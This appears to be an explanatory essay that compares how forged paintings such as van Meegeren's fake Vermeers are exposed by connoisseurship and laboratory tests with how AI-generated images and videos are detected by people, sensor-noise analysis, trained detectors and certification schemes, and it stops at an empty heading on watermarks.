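A painter leaves a limited number of works for experts to learn from. *Unlimited Editions* (Leitch and Chen, 2025) contrasts this with a model, which can produce endless variations in any style it has learned. The paper discusses why art is valuable, but the same contrast explains why attribution is hard. A list of a model's accepted works would never be complete, and it would soon be out of date because developers replace their models so often. Alibaba, for example, released its video model Wan 2.2 in July 2025 and Wan 2.6 in December.

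People seem to learn the look that popular models produce by default. Roca and colleagues suggest that players of the Microsoft game had come to expect AI images to be glossy, like studio photographs. Players did worse than chance on images without that look, including fake faces from an older kind of model and real photographs in which AI had replaced one object. The three images that players misjudged most often were all real photographs. Only 13% of players recognised the hardest one, of American troops in Afghanistan, as real. The light was unusual, and a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. To avoid the glossy look, a user can ask the model for an amateur snapshot.

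Learning to spot one model's clips can also mislead people about the next model's. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, clips that a model had animated from a still image were the easiest to spot, at 79%. In the later test by Shykula and colleagues, animated stills from LTX 2.3 and Wan 2.2 were the hardest. The subjects differed as well as the models, but a viewer who had learned from the first set that animated stills look wrong would have done badly on the second. Clips from newer models are not always harder to spot. When clips were made from text alone, the students mistook Wan 2.6's for real less often than Wan 2.2's.

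Ha and colleagues found that their 13 experts spotted only 65% of images from Adobe's Firefly, then a fairly new generator, but at least 87% from each of the others. The researchers suggest that the experts had grown used to the errors of better-known models. The evidence is thin, because the experts probably saw only a few dozen Firefly images between them, and the professional artists found Firefly images easier to spot than Midjourney images.

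The LTX 2.3 clips that looked real to the students were still among the easier ones for some detectors to identify, so the model must have left traces that people couldn't see.

#### Training and feedback

Training has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three methods, including lessons on common visual flaws. All three made people better at recognising synthetic faces, but the faces came from StyleGAN, an older generator. In a student thesis, *Is it AI?*, Ederer found that training had almost no effect on the overall accuracy of 192 people judging photorealistic images. In Pavão's experiment, repeated attempts brought only limited improvement. Kim and Kim interpret earlier research as suggesting that lists of clues may do little, while training with feedback can help under some conditions.

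There is little evidence on how long any improvement from training lasts. Even someone who remembered the training perfectly would probably need more when a new generator came out, whereas a connoisseur who learned to recognise the way Titian painted ears decades ago can still use that knowledge.

### Knowing the subject

The best argument for human judgement is that viewers may be able to spot a fake from what they know about its subject, even if they know nothing about the generator. A nurse can notice that the readings on a hospital monitor make no sense, and someone who keeps horses can see that a horse is moving wrongly. This knowledge does not go out of date when a company releases a new model. It can also expose a false caption on a real photograph.

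Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied how members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI work together to judge whether images and videos are AI-generated. The forum's collective verdict was right on 72% of the 285 posts where the answer later became known. Elmas also used AI models to classify the arguments in 10,745 comments. About 70% pointed to a visible detail, such as odd hands or blurred edges. Only 4.4% appealed to the commenter's own knowledge of the subject, and 3.9% traced the image to a source.

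These two rarer arguments, citing expertise and citing a source, tended to support the view that an image was real. Overall, 53% of the comments concluded that the image was AI, but only 35% of those citing expertise did, and 32% of those citing a source. So knowledge of the subject may be most useful for recognizing genuine pictures that look strange to everyone else. Elmas considers tracing the source one of the most reliable strategies, but the evidence is indirect. It is mainly that sources appeared about five times as often in summaries of the discussions as in single comments. The forum's rules may also have made such arguments unusually rare, because they forbid members to post the answer when the poster is testing them.

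Forum members wrongly called 55 real items AI and missed only 24 AI items. Their tendency to suspect real items grew significantly over the year. Better generators or a change in what people posted may have caused the increase, but familiarity with AI images evidently did not prevent it.

Knowing a subject helps people recognize a generated image only when the image contains something they can check. A horse owner can tell little from a generated picture of a standing horse if the model has drawn it correctly, and a generic street scene may contain nothing for an expert to check.

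### How a label changes what people see

On 12 May 2026 an anonymous artist called SHL0MS posted a cropped image of one of Monet's *Water Lilies* on X. The painting dates from about 1915 and hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich. SHL0MS captioned the picture as an AI image in the style of Monet and asked people to explain in detail what made it inferior to a real Monet. SHL0MS also added the platform's "Made with AI" label.

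In *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that people replied that the picture lacked "coherent composition" and that its greens were a muddle. One wrote more than 700 words on its faults. Several deleted their comments after SHL0MS revealed that it was a real Monet. But the oil painter Kendric Tonn wrote that the picture had depth and was "a very credible Monet". The art historian A. V. Marraccini recognised it as a detail of a late Monet because the brushstrokes resembled those in a painting at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Comparing works in this way is the connoisseur's ordinary method, and it worked here because there are plenty of accepted Monets to compare.

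Neale (2026), in *What Makes a Monet a Monet?*, concludes that people should put little trust in their ability to tell a masterpiece from an AI imitation. The post doesn't quite show this, because SHL0MS asked people for faults in the picture, not whether it was AI. People who liked the picture therefore had little reason to reply. The 6.7 million in Lichtenberg's headline is presumably the number of views, and far fewer people replied. The replies do show that people can readily find faults in a great painting once they believe a machine made it.

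Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto found in 2024 that people could not consistently tell AI images from human-made ones. Participants generally preferred the AI images, but gave lower ratings to works they believed were AI-generated. Leitch and Chen cite other experiments in which ratings fell once viewers learned that AI was involved.

How much people like a picture also affects who they think made it. *Beauty Is Human* reports that people tend to credit their favourite pictures to humans. When the favourite was AI-made, people who disliked AI art recognised this only 20% of the time, against 44% for those who liked AI art most. The people who disliked AI art were no worse than others at the task overall, so they seem to have been reluctant to believe that AI had made something they admired. Wishful thinking similarly helped van Meegeren's fake biblical Vermeer win acceptance. Expectations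 about style also influence people's guesses. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of the psychological research, reports that people tend to attribute abstract pictures to AI.

A label can only have these effects if people notice it. In *Signals of Provenance*, Ide, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 28 people, 13 of whom were blind or had low vision, while they browsed AI-generated posts on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. The participants often overlooked the platforms' labels and relied on titles, descriptions and comments instead. In the Monet case, the person who posted the picture added both a false caption and a false official label, and the caption probably influenced people more.

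## What can laboratory tests prove about a painting?

A false caption changed what people saw in a Monet. Technical analysis is attractive mainly because it examines the chemistry of the paint, which a caption cannot affect. But someone still has to interpret the results, and most tests can only show that a picture is not what the seller claims.

### Why a test can refute an attribution but not prove it

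If the original paint of a supposed Vermeer dated 1665 contains a pigment that did not exist that year, the painting was not made in 1665 and is not by Vermeer. Finding only pigments that Vermeer could have bought proves much less, because his contemporaries could have bought them too, and so can a modern forger.

The blue pigment exposed one of van Meegeren's forgeries but not another. The Art Newspaper's *Van Meegeren's secret supplies* (2010) reports that he painted Christ's robe in *The Supper at Emmaus* with natural ultramarine, which is ground from lapis lazuli and was available in Vermeer's time, so the blue did not reveal the forgery. During the war he could no longer buy it from Winsor & Newton, so he used a modern cobalt blue in the later *Christ with the Adulteress*, which went to Hermann Göring, and that pigment exposed the painting as a fake.

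A forger can also prepare for any test he knows about. Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren* explains that experts in his day tested a painting's age by swabbing it with alcohol and trying to push in a heated needle, because old oil paint is hard and does not dissolve. Van Meegeren mixed phenol-formaldehyde into his paint and baked the finished picture, which turned the mixture into Bakelite, an early plastic. This imitated the hardness of old paint, but it left a substance that no seventeenth-century painter could have used.

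Even a refutation can be disputed. A restorer may have added a modern pigment during a repair, so analysts need to show that it belongs to the original paint. *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish teaching text by Grøn, reports that some people who still believed the van Meegerens were genuine argued that the pictures contained so little resin that they might have absorbed it in poor storage.

These tests are possible because a painter's materials have a history before they are used. The oil came from seeds that ripened in a particular year, the lead came from a particular mine, and a reused canvas may still carry traces of someone else's picture. A forger can choose the materials but cannot fully control their age, source or history. The forger is also limited to the knowledge of the time, while laboratories can keep testing the picture for centuries.

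### Dating a picture by its pigments

Titanium white, a synthetic white consisting mainly of titanium dioxide, is the standard example of a pigment that gives a date. According to the *Titanium white* entry in CAMEO, an online encyclopedia from the Museum of Fine Arts, Boston, manufacturers developed the industrial processes from about 1910. Companies in Norway and the United States reached full production in 1918 and 1919. Titanium white in the original paint of a picture dated 1914 is therefore strong evidence of forgery, and it helped to expose the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi. Analysts may still have to argue about what a painter could have obtained so soon after the pigment's invention. Finding it in the original paint of a supposed Vermeer would settle the matter, because he painted in the seventeenth century.

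The absence of titanium white is weak evidence that a painting is early. Many painters were slow to adopt the pigment, so a genuine picture from 1930 may contain none, and a forger can use lead white instead. When titanium white is present, its exact type can narrow the date further. Most titanium white of the 1920s was mixed with barium sulfate or calcium sulfate, and white pigments based on rutile, a crystal form of titanium dioxide, reached the market only in the 1940s.

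*Uncovering modern paint forgeries by radiocarbon dating* (Hendriks et al., 2019) describes materials from the wrong period as the most conclusive evidence of forgery so far. But a pigment gives only a painting's earliest possible date. If a forger avoids every modern pigment, the pigments will be consistent with the claimed date.

### Looking beneath the surface

X-rays pass through canvas and many pigments fairly easily, but lead white blocks them, so an X-ray image mostly shows where the lead white is, in all the layers at once. This was a problem for van Meegeren, who bought cheap old paintings and scraped off the paint to get canvases of the right age. Grøn explains that van Meegeren could not remove all the paint without damaging the canvases, and that he wanted to keep some old cracks to help the new paint look aged.

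X-rays showed a battle scene with horses and warriors under Han van Meegeren's *Christ with the Adulteress* and a hunting scene under his *Last Supper*. Investigators found a receipt among his papers for a hunting scene by A. Hondius, and in 1948 a photograph of that painting turned up and matched the X-ray. The receipt and the X-ray together are much better evidence than either would be alone, since they connect the *Last Supper* canvas to van Meegeren.

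The results for *The Supper at Emmaus* were less clear. Van Meegeren said he had painted it over a *Raising of Lazarus*, but the X-ray showed only hints of something underneath. Vermeer might have painted over a failed start of his own, so a reused canvas did not prove that van Meegeren was the painter.

The court's investigators, led by the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans, found other discrepancies. *Counting Vermeer*, a study from the RKD, the Dutch institute for art history, explains that in genuine old master paintings, surface cracks correspond to those in the X-ray. The confiscated pictures had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-rays. In X-rays, their faces also had much less contrast between light and shadow than the face of *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. The cracks are evidence of how the paint aged, while the contrast is evidence of a painter's habits, like the ears and thumbs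 Morelli studied.

Infrared light penetrates many paints that look opaque, while carbon black absorbs it. An infrared image can therefore reveal a drawing in charcoal or black paint under the finished picture. *First Steps in Vermeer's Creative Process* describes how researchers at the National Gallery of Art in Washington imaged the painted sketch and first layer of colour in two Vermeer paintings without taking new samples for the images. They found that he worked more freely at this stage than anyone had known. Artnet News' *The National Gallery of Art Just Discovered That One of Its Four…* gives an example from *Woman Holding a Balance*, in which the scales originally hung askew.

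A change like this counts against the picture being a copy, because a copyist already knows where the scales should go. It is weaker evidence against forgery if the forger invents a new composition, as van Meegeren did, because he may also change his mind.

### The lead-210 test

Van Meegeren's conviction in 1947 did not convince everyone. Grøn notes that in 1951 one believer published a long book defending *The Supper at Emmaus* and *The Last Supper* as genuine Vermeers. In the 1960s the American chemist Bernard Keisch and his colleagues developed a way to answer the question by testing the lead white in the paint.

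#### Why fresh lead white is out of balance

Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through a chain of radioactive elements into stable lead. One element in the chain is radium-226, which has a half-life of 1,600 years, meaning that half of its atoms decay in that time. Lead-210, a radioactive form of lead further down the chain, has a half-life of only 22 years.

Keisch's booklet for young readers, *The Mysterious Box* (1970), compares the decay chain to a series of lakes connected by waterfalls. As long as the top lake is full, each lower lake gains water as fast as it loses it. Similarly, in undisturbed ore, radium decay replaces lead-210 as fast as the lead-210 decays, so both produce the same number of disintegrations per minute.

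Smelting largely cuts off the supply of new lead-210, because usually 90 to 95% of the radium that produces it goes into the waste. The existing lead-210 behaves chemically like any other lead and stays with the metal. Fresh lead white therefore contains far more lead-210 than its remaining radium can replace. This surplus halves every 22 years, so after a century or more little of it is left, and the readings for lead-210 and radium are about equal again.

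#### The equation

Let *y* be the number of lead-210 atoms in a gram of lead, and let λ be the fraction of them that decays per unit of time. Let *r* be the number of radium atoms that decay in the same time, each of which soon becomes a new lead-210 atom. Radium decays so slowly that *r* is nearly constant over 300 years. The number of lead-210 atoms then changes at the rate

dy/dt = r − λy

Solving this for paint of age *t* that started with *y*₀ atoms, and rearranging, gives

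λy₀ = λy·e^(λt) − r(e^(λt) − 1)

Here λy is the lead-210 reading today and λy₀ is what it would have been when the pigment was new. Because the half-life is 22 years, e^(λt) equals 2^(t/22).

The equation can't be solved for the age because nobody knows a particular painting's starting value. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967), in *Dating and Authenticating Works of Art by Measurement of Natural Alpha Emitters*, found that lead ores ranged from almost no radioactivity to about 170 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead. They gave up on calculating exact ages, but one can still assume the claimed age is right and check whether it implies a possible starting value. Among about 68 values for ores, metals, lead compounds and paints, the most common starting value was about 16, and the highest were between 100 and 200.

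#### The result for *The Supper at Emmaus*

Grøn gives the measurements for *The Supper at Emmaus* as 8.5 disintegrations per minute per gram for lead-210 and 0.8 for radium. The lead-210 figure comes from polonium-210, a product of its decay that is easier to measure and disintegrates at practically the same rate. If Vermeer painted the picture, it was about 300 years old at the time of the test, and 2^(300/22) is about 12,734. The equation then gives

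λy₀ = (8.5 × 12,734) − (0.8 × 12,733) ≈ 98,050

This is almost 500 times the top of Keisch's range. Grøn calculates that it would require ore containing around 15% uranium. That calculation treats the ore as if it were all lead, but if the ore were half lead, the figure would be nearer 7%. Both figures are implausible, since uranium averages about 2.7 parts per million in the earth's crust and makes up only a few percent of even exceptional lead ores.

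If van Meegeren told the truth and the paint was about 30 years old, the same equation gives a starting value of about 21, which is ordinary. Even a starting value of 200 would make the paint only about a century old, too recent for Vermeer, who died in 1675. Keisch's booklet goes further and says that the paint in the suspected van Meegerens could not have been more than 30 or 40 years old. The equation alone does not support so precise a limit, but ruling out Vermeer doesn't require one. Three other pictures linked to van Meegeren also failed the test, with implied starting values between about 102,000 and 157,000.

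#### What could go wrong with the test

Multiplying by 12,734 also magnifies any measurement error. Keisch and Feller's team tested a Dutch still life from about 1700 and got readings of 2.34 for lead-210 and 1.60 for radium. The margins of error on these readings overlap, so the true values may be equal, but treating the readings as exact would imply a starting value above 3,000, which is also impossible. The team found essentially no imbalance in any of its ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier, while in *The Supper at Emmaus*, lead-210 was more than ten times as active as radium.

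Impurities can distort the result in either direction. When the team mixed 10% gypsum, a common ingredient in the ground layer of paintings, into lead white, the radium reading fell to about a quarter of its true value, which could make old paint seem modern. Some natural mineral pigments are radioactive enough to make modern paint seem old. Analysts therefore need a fairly pure sample of lead white, about 20 milligrams according to Keisch's booklet.

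A painting that passes the lead-210 test is probably at least a century old, but it could still be a seventeenth-century imitation. A modern forgery could probably also pass if its lead white were made from old lead, since the team found almost no radioactivity in a sixteenth-century English pipe. Fakes also become harder to catch as they age. By the same equation, the lead-210 reading for *The Supper at Emmaus* should have fallen to about 2 by 2026, with radium still at 0.8, and in another century the two readings would be almost impossible to tell apart.

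### Radiocarbon from nuclear tests

Radiocarbon dating measures carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that plants absorb from the air as they grow. They stop absorbing it when they are harvested, and what they have decays at a known rate. Canvas comes from plant fibres, and the oil that binds paint usually comes from seeds, so the method can date the harvest that each came from.

Nuclear weapons tests made radiocarbon dating much more precise for recent materials. Lopatka's *A speck of paint is enough to spot counterfeit art* explains that neutrons from the bombs collided with nitrogen in the atmosphere and produced more carbon-14. The level rose steeply from the 1950s and has fallen since large-scale testing in the atmosphere ended in the 1960s. Oil with the extra carbon-14 must come from seeds that grew after the tests began.

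Hendriks and colleagues tried the method on a known forgery, a folk-art picture signed "Sarah Honn" and dated May 5, 1866. The American forger Robert Trotter had admitted at his trial that he painted it in 1985. The team took one canvas fibre and a chip of paint weighing less than 200 micrograms, about a hundredth of the sample Keisch's test needed. ETH Zurich's *Exposing modern forgers* (2019) reports that only 10 micrograms of carbon remained to be dated after chemical purification.

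The canvas was consistent with the nineteenth century, though Lopatka gives its possible range as the late 1600s to the mid-1900s. The oil came from seeds harvested in either 1958–1961 or 1983–1989. Both periods are possible because carbon-14 in the air reached the same level once as it rose and again as it fell. Either period rules out 1866, and the later one fits Trotter's confession.

The test can catch forgers who use old materials. A forger can scrape old pigment off a worthless painting, but he still has to mix it with fresh oil. To make sure they were dating the oil, the researchers looked for a spot where all the pigments were inorganic.

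This demonstration used one picture whose history the researchers already knew, so it gives no error rate. Layers of varnish or earlier conservation work can make the result less clear. *Unexpected presence of 14C in inorganic pigment for an absolute dating* also warns that synthetic resins from restoration can contaminate the oil. The harvest date is not quite the date of the painting. Brock, Eastaugh and colleagues (2018), in *Bomb-pulse radiocarbon dating of modern paintings on canvas*, investigated a delay of several years between the harvest of the canvas fibres and the completion of a picture.

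Bomb carbon is better suited than lead-210 to detecting a forgery from the 1980s, but it would not have helped with van Meegeren, whose oil came from seeds harvested before the nuclear tests. Ordinary radiocarbon dating probably would not have settled his case either, because it gives such broad dates for the centuries before 1950. Lead-210 was well suited to a forgery from the 1930s.

### The right materials in another painter's hands

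More recent research traces where a pigment came from. Lead has several stable isotopes, and their proportions differ between ore deposits, so the pigment lead white retains some evidence of its source. VU Amsterdam reported in 2025 that the geochemists D'Imporzano and Davies had worked with the Rijksmuseum on samples from eight undisputed Vermeers. They also sampled later overpaint on *Girl Reading a Letter* and a *Guitar Player* whose attribution is uncertain. The isotopes can help to identify later restorations and forgeries, and a forger would struggle to match them without old lead. But they identify only the supply of lead, and other Dutch painters could have bought from the same one.

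*Girl with a Flute*, at the National Gallery of Art, shows that matching materials may not settle who made a painting. Its painter used green earth in the shadows of the face, as Vermeer did, but *Vermeer's Studio and the Girl with a Flute* records differences in technique. In *A Lady Writing*, Vermeer used coarser particles of yellow pigment in the lower layer and finer ones on top. In a sample of flesh paint from *Girl with a Flute*, the red particles are coarser on top, measuring up to 4 thousandths of a millimetre in the final layer and less than 2 in the lower one. The surface also contains far more broken brush bristles than the researchers had seen in Vermeer's final paint elsewhere, and some of the paint underneath had wrinkled so badly that the painter scraped it off before continuing.

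The museum concluded that Vermeer did not paint the picture. None of these findings is an anachronism, so the conclusion depends on comparing one painter's habits with another's, as a connoisseur would, but under a microscope. It also depends on how much Vermeer's own technique varied, which is hard to judge because fewer than forty of his paintings survive.

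## Do image generators leave traces that can be tested?

An image generator uses no paint or canvas that a laboratory could test, but its calculations can leave regular patterns in the pixels. These patterns are less durable than a pigment, since saving the file again may weaken them and the next model may leave different ones. The closest thing to physical evidence in an image file comes from a camera.

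### The noise of a camera sensor

Small flaws in manufacturing make each pixel of a camera's sensor read slightly too bright or too dark, by the same proportion in every picture. The pattern differs from one sensor to the next, and its technical name is photo response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Martin, Maxion and Newman (2024), in *Forensic Camera Identification*, describe an image I as

I = I₀ + I₀K + Θ

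Here I₀ is the picture that a flawless sensor would have recorded, K is the sensor's pattern, and Θ is all the other noise.

To estimate K, an examiner collects about 30 pictures from the camera. Software smooths the noise out of each one, and subtracting the smoothed picture from the original leaves a residue, W. The residue contains the pattern, along with random noise and remnants of the scene. Combining the residues, pixel by pixel, cancels most of what is not the pattern:

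K ≈ ΣWI / ΣI²

The examiner then extracts the residue of the questioned picture and compares it with the camera's pattern. If the camera took the picture, the two should correlate strongly when they are aligned exactly and hardly at all when one is shifted sideways. The score is the squared correlation in the aligned position divided by the average squared correlation in shifted positions. A score above 60 counts as a match.

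That threshold comes from a study of about a million Flickr photographs taken with some 6,900 cameras. The method found 97.6% of the true matches and made a false match about once in 42,000 comparisons. But people mostly put their better pictures on Flickr. Martin and colleagues tested 8,400 phone pictures, including some deliberately made too dark or too bright. The dark pictures produced a false match about once in 200 comparisons, and the method found only 83% of the true matches for the bright ones.

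Newer phones are a bigger problem because they process every picture heavily. *A leak in PRNU based source identification* (2020) warned that this processing could make phones of the same model hard to tell apart, and *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traces some false matches to diagonal patterns in pictures from Samsung phones. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*. They set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons with the wrong phone would count as matches, which is far too lenient for a court. Even so, the standard score found only 11% of the true matches for one group of iPhones.

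The team then subtracted the picture's average score against other phones with the same model and software. This removes the part of the pattern that those phones share, and raised the figure for the same iPhones from 11% to 94%. For Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the figure rose only from 51% to 60%. The correction assumes that the right phone is among the candidates, and no group had more than six phones, so Loison and colleagues do not consider it ready for real cases. Vermeer's lead white presents a similar difficulty, because other painters could have bought it from the same supplier.

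The pattern can also show that a photograph has been edited. In *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise*, Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan look for regions of a photograph where the camera's pattern is missing.

Sensor noise is most useful for exposing a generated image when someone claims to have taken it with a particular phone. An examiner can ask for the phone, take some pictures with it and compare their noise with the image's, much as a laboratory tests a painting attributed to Vermeer. If nobody names a camera, the examiner has nothing to compare the image with. A match also doesn't show whether someone staged the scene, and researchers have studied ways to forge the noise pattern.

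### What a generator leaves behind

Francesco Marra and colleagues showed in 2019 that each generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of image generator, leaves its own pattern in its pictures. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this and later work on generator traces. Two causes of these traces are fairly well understood.

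Upsampling is one source of these traces. Many generators work on a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in steps to the size of the finished picture. Each step calculates several new values from the same few old ones, so neighbouring pixels can be related more regularly than in a photograph. A detector called NPR, published in 2024, looks for these relationships.

The other is the autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short code and the other expands the code back into a picture. Models such as Stable Diffusion generate a code, which the expanding network turns into a picture. Passing that picture through the autoencoder usually changes it little. A real photograph tends to lose more, because it contains detail that the code cannot represent. A detector can therefore test a picture by measuring how much the autoencoder changes it.

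Most detectors are neural networks trained on images that people have labelled as real or generated. Designers often direct them towards fine detail. The detector that Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIGI-26* receives, among other inputs, the difference between each pixel and the average of its neighbours, and the detail lost when software halves the picture's size and enlarges it again.

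A network will use any difference that separates the two groups of examples, including an accidental one. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes a compression bias in GenImage, a standard collection of test images, and corrects for it by applying JPEG compression to all generated images. Without the correction, a detector could do well partly by recognising JPEG files. The painting software trained only on Raphael's Madonnas had a similar weakness.

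### How well detectors do on new generators

Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, matched them with as many real ones, and saved every image as a JPEG in the same way. They tested 15 existing detectors as their developers had released them. Accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Twelve of the 15 caught less than 12% of the generated images because they labeled almost everything real.

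The team then retrained the detectors on a small part of the collection, averaging about 240 images per generator. Accuracy rose to between 55% and 87%, and the team's own detector reached 88.5%. So generators of 2026 do leave traces that survive JPEG compression, and software can learn them from a few hundred examples per generator. But someone has to collect those examples first, and the retrained detectors were tested on generators whose images they had already seen in training.

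In *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) tested twenty detectors on ten generators, using 100 real and 100 generated images for each. They report that the best accuracy fell from 99.5% on generators from 2022 to 76% on those from 2026. Their detailed results do not support the second figure, since a detector called FerretNet scored 98% and 99.5% on the two generators from 2026. FerretNet did no better than chance on two older versions of Stable Diffusion. Another detector, OmniAID, scored 98% on the oldest generator but about 50% on OpenAI's newer GPT Image-2. A detector's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on a picture from an unknown source.

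Both tests included the detector NPR. It scored about 80% on the two 2026 generators in the test by Hashmi and colleagues, but only 52% in the test by Ding's team. Both teams made the images a standard size, but Ding's team also gave them all the same compression. This may have destroyed the traces that NPR relies on. NPR may also have detected differences in compression between the real and generated files in the test by Hashmi and colleagues.

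*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a detector called FOX on 14 generators released after December 2024. Given one real and one generated image at random, FOX would rate the generated one as more suspicious about 93% of the time. Four rival methods trained on the same images scored 83% to 89%, so much of the improvement over older detectors may come from better training images. These figures measure only how well a detector ranks images. To label an image fake, a user must also choose a threshold score, and a threshold that works for one generator may not work for another.

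#### Fakes that people actually shared

Test collections usually consist of pictures that researchers generated themselves. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, most of them found through news reports and fact-checks, along with 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One of them, which the team had trained, averaged 95% accuracy on eight other collections but scored 61% on this one.

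Many of these fakes are small edits. In one, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. Nearly all of the picture is unaltered, so there is little for a detector to find.

General-purpose AI models did better, catching 52% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagging 6% of the photographs. Some of this success probably came from knowledge of the world. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because it had information that the sign survived the wildfire. Some also came from the rest of the post. When Yu and colleagues cropped the posts containing 126 of the fakes to the picture alone, the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol caught fell from 62% to 34%. That model had scored 93% on the portraits described earlier, which each showed a single face.

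#### Video

A video gives a detector more evidence than a still image does, because objects and faces may change unnaturally from one frame to the next. But a detector for still images can miss these changes, and many video detectors analyze mainly faces. Video compression also removes fine detail, and platforms often recompress uploaded clips.

Hashmi and colleagues tested three video detectors on 50 real and 50 generated clips that had circulated on social media in 2024. Given one real and one generated clip, the best detector would rate the generated one as more suspicious only about 62% of the time, and the other two were close to chance. The sample is small, and the detectors are older designs, so newer ones may well do better. Still, the result shows that a detector built for one kind of fake can do poorly on ordinary clips from social media.

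### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector will often be wrong when it flags an image, if synthetic images are rare. Suppose that 2% of the images on a site are synthetic, and that a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of real ones. Among 10,000 images, 200 are synthetic, and the detector flags 190 of these. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 real images, which is 490. Only 190 of its 680 flags are right:

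190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 28%

The detector is much more useful for images that someone already has reason to doubt. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied posts on X that users had marked as misleading in Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced fact-checking system. About 16% of the image posts contained AI-generated pictures. At that rate, 78% of the images the detector flagged would be AI-generated. The table repeats the calculation for three of the systems Yu and colleagues tested.

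| System | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged | Flags that are right if 2% are synthetic | Flags that are right if 16% are synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector in the example | 95% | 5% | 28% | 78% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general-purpose model) | 60% | 1.6% | 44% | 88% |
| B-Free (specialised detector) | 36% | 3.1% | 19% | 69% |
| FakeVLM (specialised language model) | 67% | 50% | 3% | 20% |

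Gemini's flags are more reliable than the example detector's because it makes fewer false alarms, even though it catches far fewer fakes. When the large majority of images are real, the false alarm rate matters most. Art laboratories rarely have this problem because people seldom pay to test a picture that nobody doubts.

Chrysidis and colleagues also found that detectors became steadily worse at distinguishing real from synthetic images on X. Even a perfect detector would have correctly classified the material in 60% of the misleading image posts and 76% of the misleading video posts as real, because those posts used genuine material with a false description.

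### Certifying real images instead

Hashmi and colleagues suggest certifying authentic images instead of detecting fake ones. If their system can't certify an image, it abstains rather than calling it fake. They set its threshold so that it should mistakenly certify at most 1% of generated images.

Given a caption of the picture, the system runs a publicly available generator backwards to find the random noise that would have produced the picture, then runs it forwards from that noise. If the result closely matches the original, anyone with that generator could have made the picture, so the system abstains from certifying it and shows the reconstruction as evidence. It issues a certificate only if none of the generators it tries can reproduce the picture.

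The system measures the match by combining comparisons of pixels, structure, visual similarity and subject matter into a score between 0 and 1, where a low score means a close match. Subject matter was the most informative of the four, but generated pictures averaged 0.967 on it and real ones 0.929, so the two groups overlap considerably.

The team then scores pictures known to be generated and sets the threshold so that 99% of them score below it. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold is 0.0365. An attacker might subtly alter a generated picture to raise its score, so the team also alters its own pictures in this way and sets a stricter threshold of 0.038. The calibration set contains 1,000 generated pictures, so the top 1% is only ten pictures and the thresholds are somewhat imprecise.

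Most existing detectors fail this standard. OmniAID correctly classified 93% of the images in one of the team's tests, but when its threshold was set to let through only 1% of generated images, it could certify almost no real ones.

#### How few images qualify

The team used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to score 3,000 images from Reddit. With the threshold for a 2022 generator, 1,116 (37%) would qualify. With the thresholds for four setups based on 2024 models, only 55 to 79 would. The paper presents this as a sign that images are becoming harder to verify, but the team applied all five thresholds to the same scores and did not test how well each generator reproduced the images. Nobody had checked which images were real, either, and one search category was AI art.

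Even if the system certifies no more than 1% of synthetic images, many of its certificates could be wrong when synthetic images are common. Suppose it certifies about 2.6% of real photographs, the highest of the newer Reddit figures. If 2% of the images it checks are synthetic, about 99% of its certificates would be right. If a newsroom receives 10,000 disputed images and half are synthetic, the system could certify up to 50 synthetic images and about 130 real ones, so more than a quarter of its certificates might be wrong.

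The method also favours complicated pictures, because generators have trouble reproducing fine text and overlapping objects. A genuine photograph of an empty beach might never qualify. Each check takes about 12 seconds per generator, which is practical for a disputed news photograph but not for everything on a social network. For video, the team averaged the scores of eight frames and found that real clips tended to score higher, but it has not set a threshold.

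#### Comparison with the laboratory

Testing whether a generator can reproduce a picture is similar to testing a painting's pigments in a laboratory, except that it tries to exclude the forger's tool instead of the artist. A pigment introduced after Vermeer's death rules him out, but pigments from his time don't prove that he made the painting. Similarly, if a generator cannot reproduce a picture, that is evidence that the picture did not come from that generator. A close reconstruction is inconclusive, because a generator can also reproduce some real photographs.

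Once a laboratory has excluded Vermeer as the painter, the buyer knows that the picture is not a Vermeer. Excluding a handful of public models does not show that an image wasn't AI-generated, because it could have come from a private model, which the system cannot run backwards. Someone could also have assembled the image from several sources, and such images may be hard to reproduce even if every part is synthetic.

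A certificate may fail when a better generator comes out, a problem that doesn't arise with evidence such as a pigment too modern for Vermeer. Hashmi and colleagues therefore propose dating each certificate, listing the generators tested, and revoking it if a newer model can reproduce the picture. The 1% figure also has a weaker basis than the lead-210 test. Radioactive lead decays at the same rate whatever a forger does, whereas the error rate was measured for certain models on a sample of pictures, and holds only for pictures and attacks like those in the sample.

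### Watermarks as deliberate traces

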